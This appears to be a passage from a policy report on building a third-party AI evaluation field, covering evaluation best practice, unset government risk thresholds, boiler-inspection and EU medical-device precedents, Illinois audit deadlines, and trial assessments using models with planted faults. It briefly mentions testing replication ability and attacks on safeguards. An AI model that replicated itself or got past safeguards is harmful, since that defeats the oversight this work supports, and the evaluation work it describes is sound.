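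Its advice is sound. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before choosing a test, and check whether the questions may have appeared in a model's training data. They should compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. When comparing two models, they should score both the same way, but may need to prompt each differently to get its best performance. They should record each change to the prompts and its effect on the result.

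The document excludes most of the work that a certificate on serious harm would require. It doesn't cover detailed methods for testing agents, attacks on safeguards, a model's tendencies, or trials of whether AI helps people do something dangerous. It also leaves out how to build new tests and interpret results. An evaluator could follow every recommendation and still have no agreed way to test replication or decide what a failed attempt proves. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test, which use less computing power, count as good practice. Small evaluators need to know this before they can budget for an assessment.

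UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to focus particularly on agents next. Some members have also published their own guidance. The Canadian institute recommends explaining an evaluation's purpose and methods openly while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

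The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions of an evaluation and complements the network's advice on methods, but evaluators wrote it for themselves. OpenAI issued its own evaluation playbook in May 2026, but a developer can't settle the rules by which outsiders judge it.

The EU's Code sets stricter requirements for results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Code requires evaluations to show internal validity (the test supports its conclusion), external validity (the conclusion applies outside the test) and reproducibility (another team can repeat the test). These are the right requirements, though much current work would struggle to show external validity.

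No government has said how much replication ability or help with a weapon is too much. Evaluators can advise on where to set the limit, but the choice involves how much risk the public should bear, and a private organisation has no mandate to decide that. Until a government sets a limit, evaluators will mostly check companies against limits the companies chose.

### Whether a legal duty creates evaluators

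A duty to use evaluators creates demand at once, but people can become qualified only if they have the time and a place to learn the work. Germany's boiler inspectors built their expertise before they had a legal role. Boiler owners elsewhere in Germany copied the inspection association founded after the brewery explosion of 1865. In the 1870s, Prussia began to exempt boilers from official inspection if their owners belonged to an approved association. The state could rely on these inspectors because they already had a record, and the exemption gave more owners a reason to join.

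AI evaluators have a harder task than boiler inspectors did. Boilers failed often enough for inspectors to learn which faults mattered, and an inspector could test one by filling it with water under pressure. AI evaluators have no long series of past catastrophes to learn from. Factory owners also had a direct interest in strict inspection, because an explosion would destroy their own factory, while an AI developer might bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe.

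Requiring outside evaluation before enough evaluators are qualified can cause delays, as it did for medical devices in the European Union. In 2017, the EU adopted stricter rules under which the private bodies that certify devices had to qualify again. Too few did so in time to handle the manufacturers' applications, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. A similar shortage could occur in Illinois, where every large AI developer will need an auditor in the same year.

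A distant deadline can still help, because an evaluator that knows developers will need audits in 2028 can recruit in 2027, and donors and investors have a better reason to pay for training. Illinois has set such a deadline, and METR's president expects clear rules to make hiring easier. But a deadline alone is a weak incentive to train people who can test for dangerous capabilities, because a firm can satisfy the Illinois law without being able to do so.

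Before these duties begin, governments could run trial assessments. A state institute could give several candidates the same model with known faults planted in it and compare what each one found. Those that did well could receive provisional licences for the risks they had shown they could assess, so a good biology team could get a licence without also hiring cybersecurity experts. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual report on how many licensed IVOs exist and how much work they can take on. A government could begin collecting those figures now and set a start date for compulsory assessments once it knew how many the field could do well.
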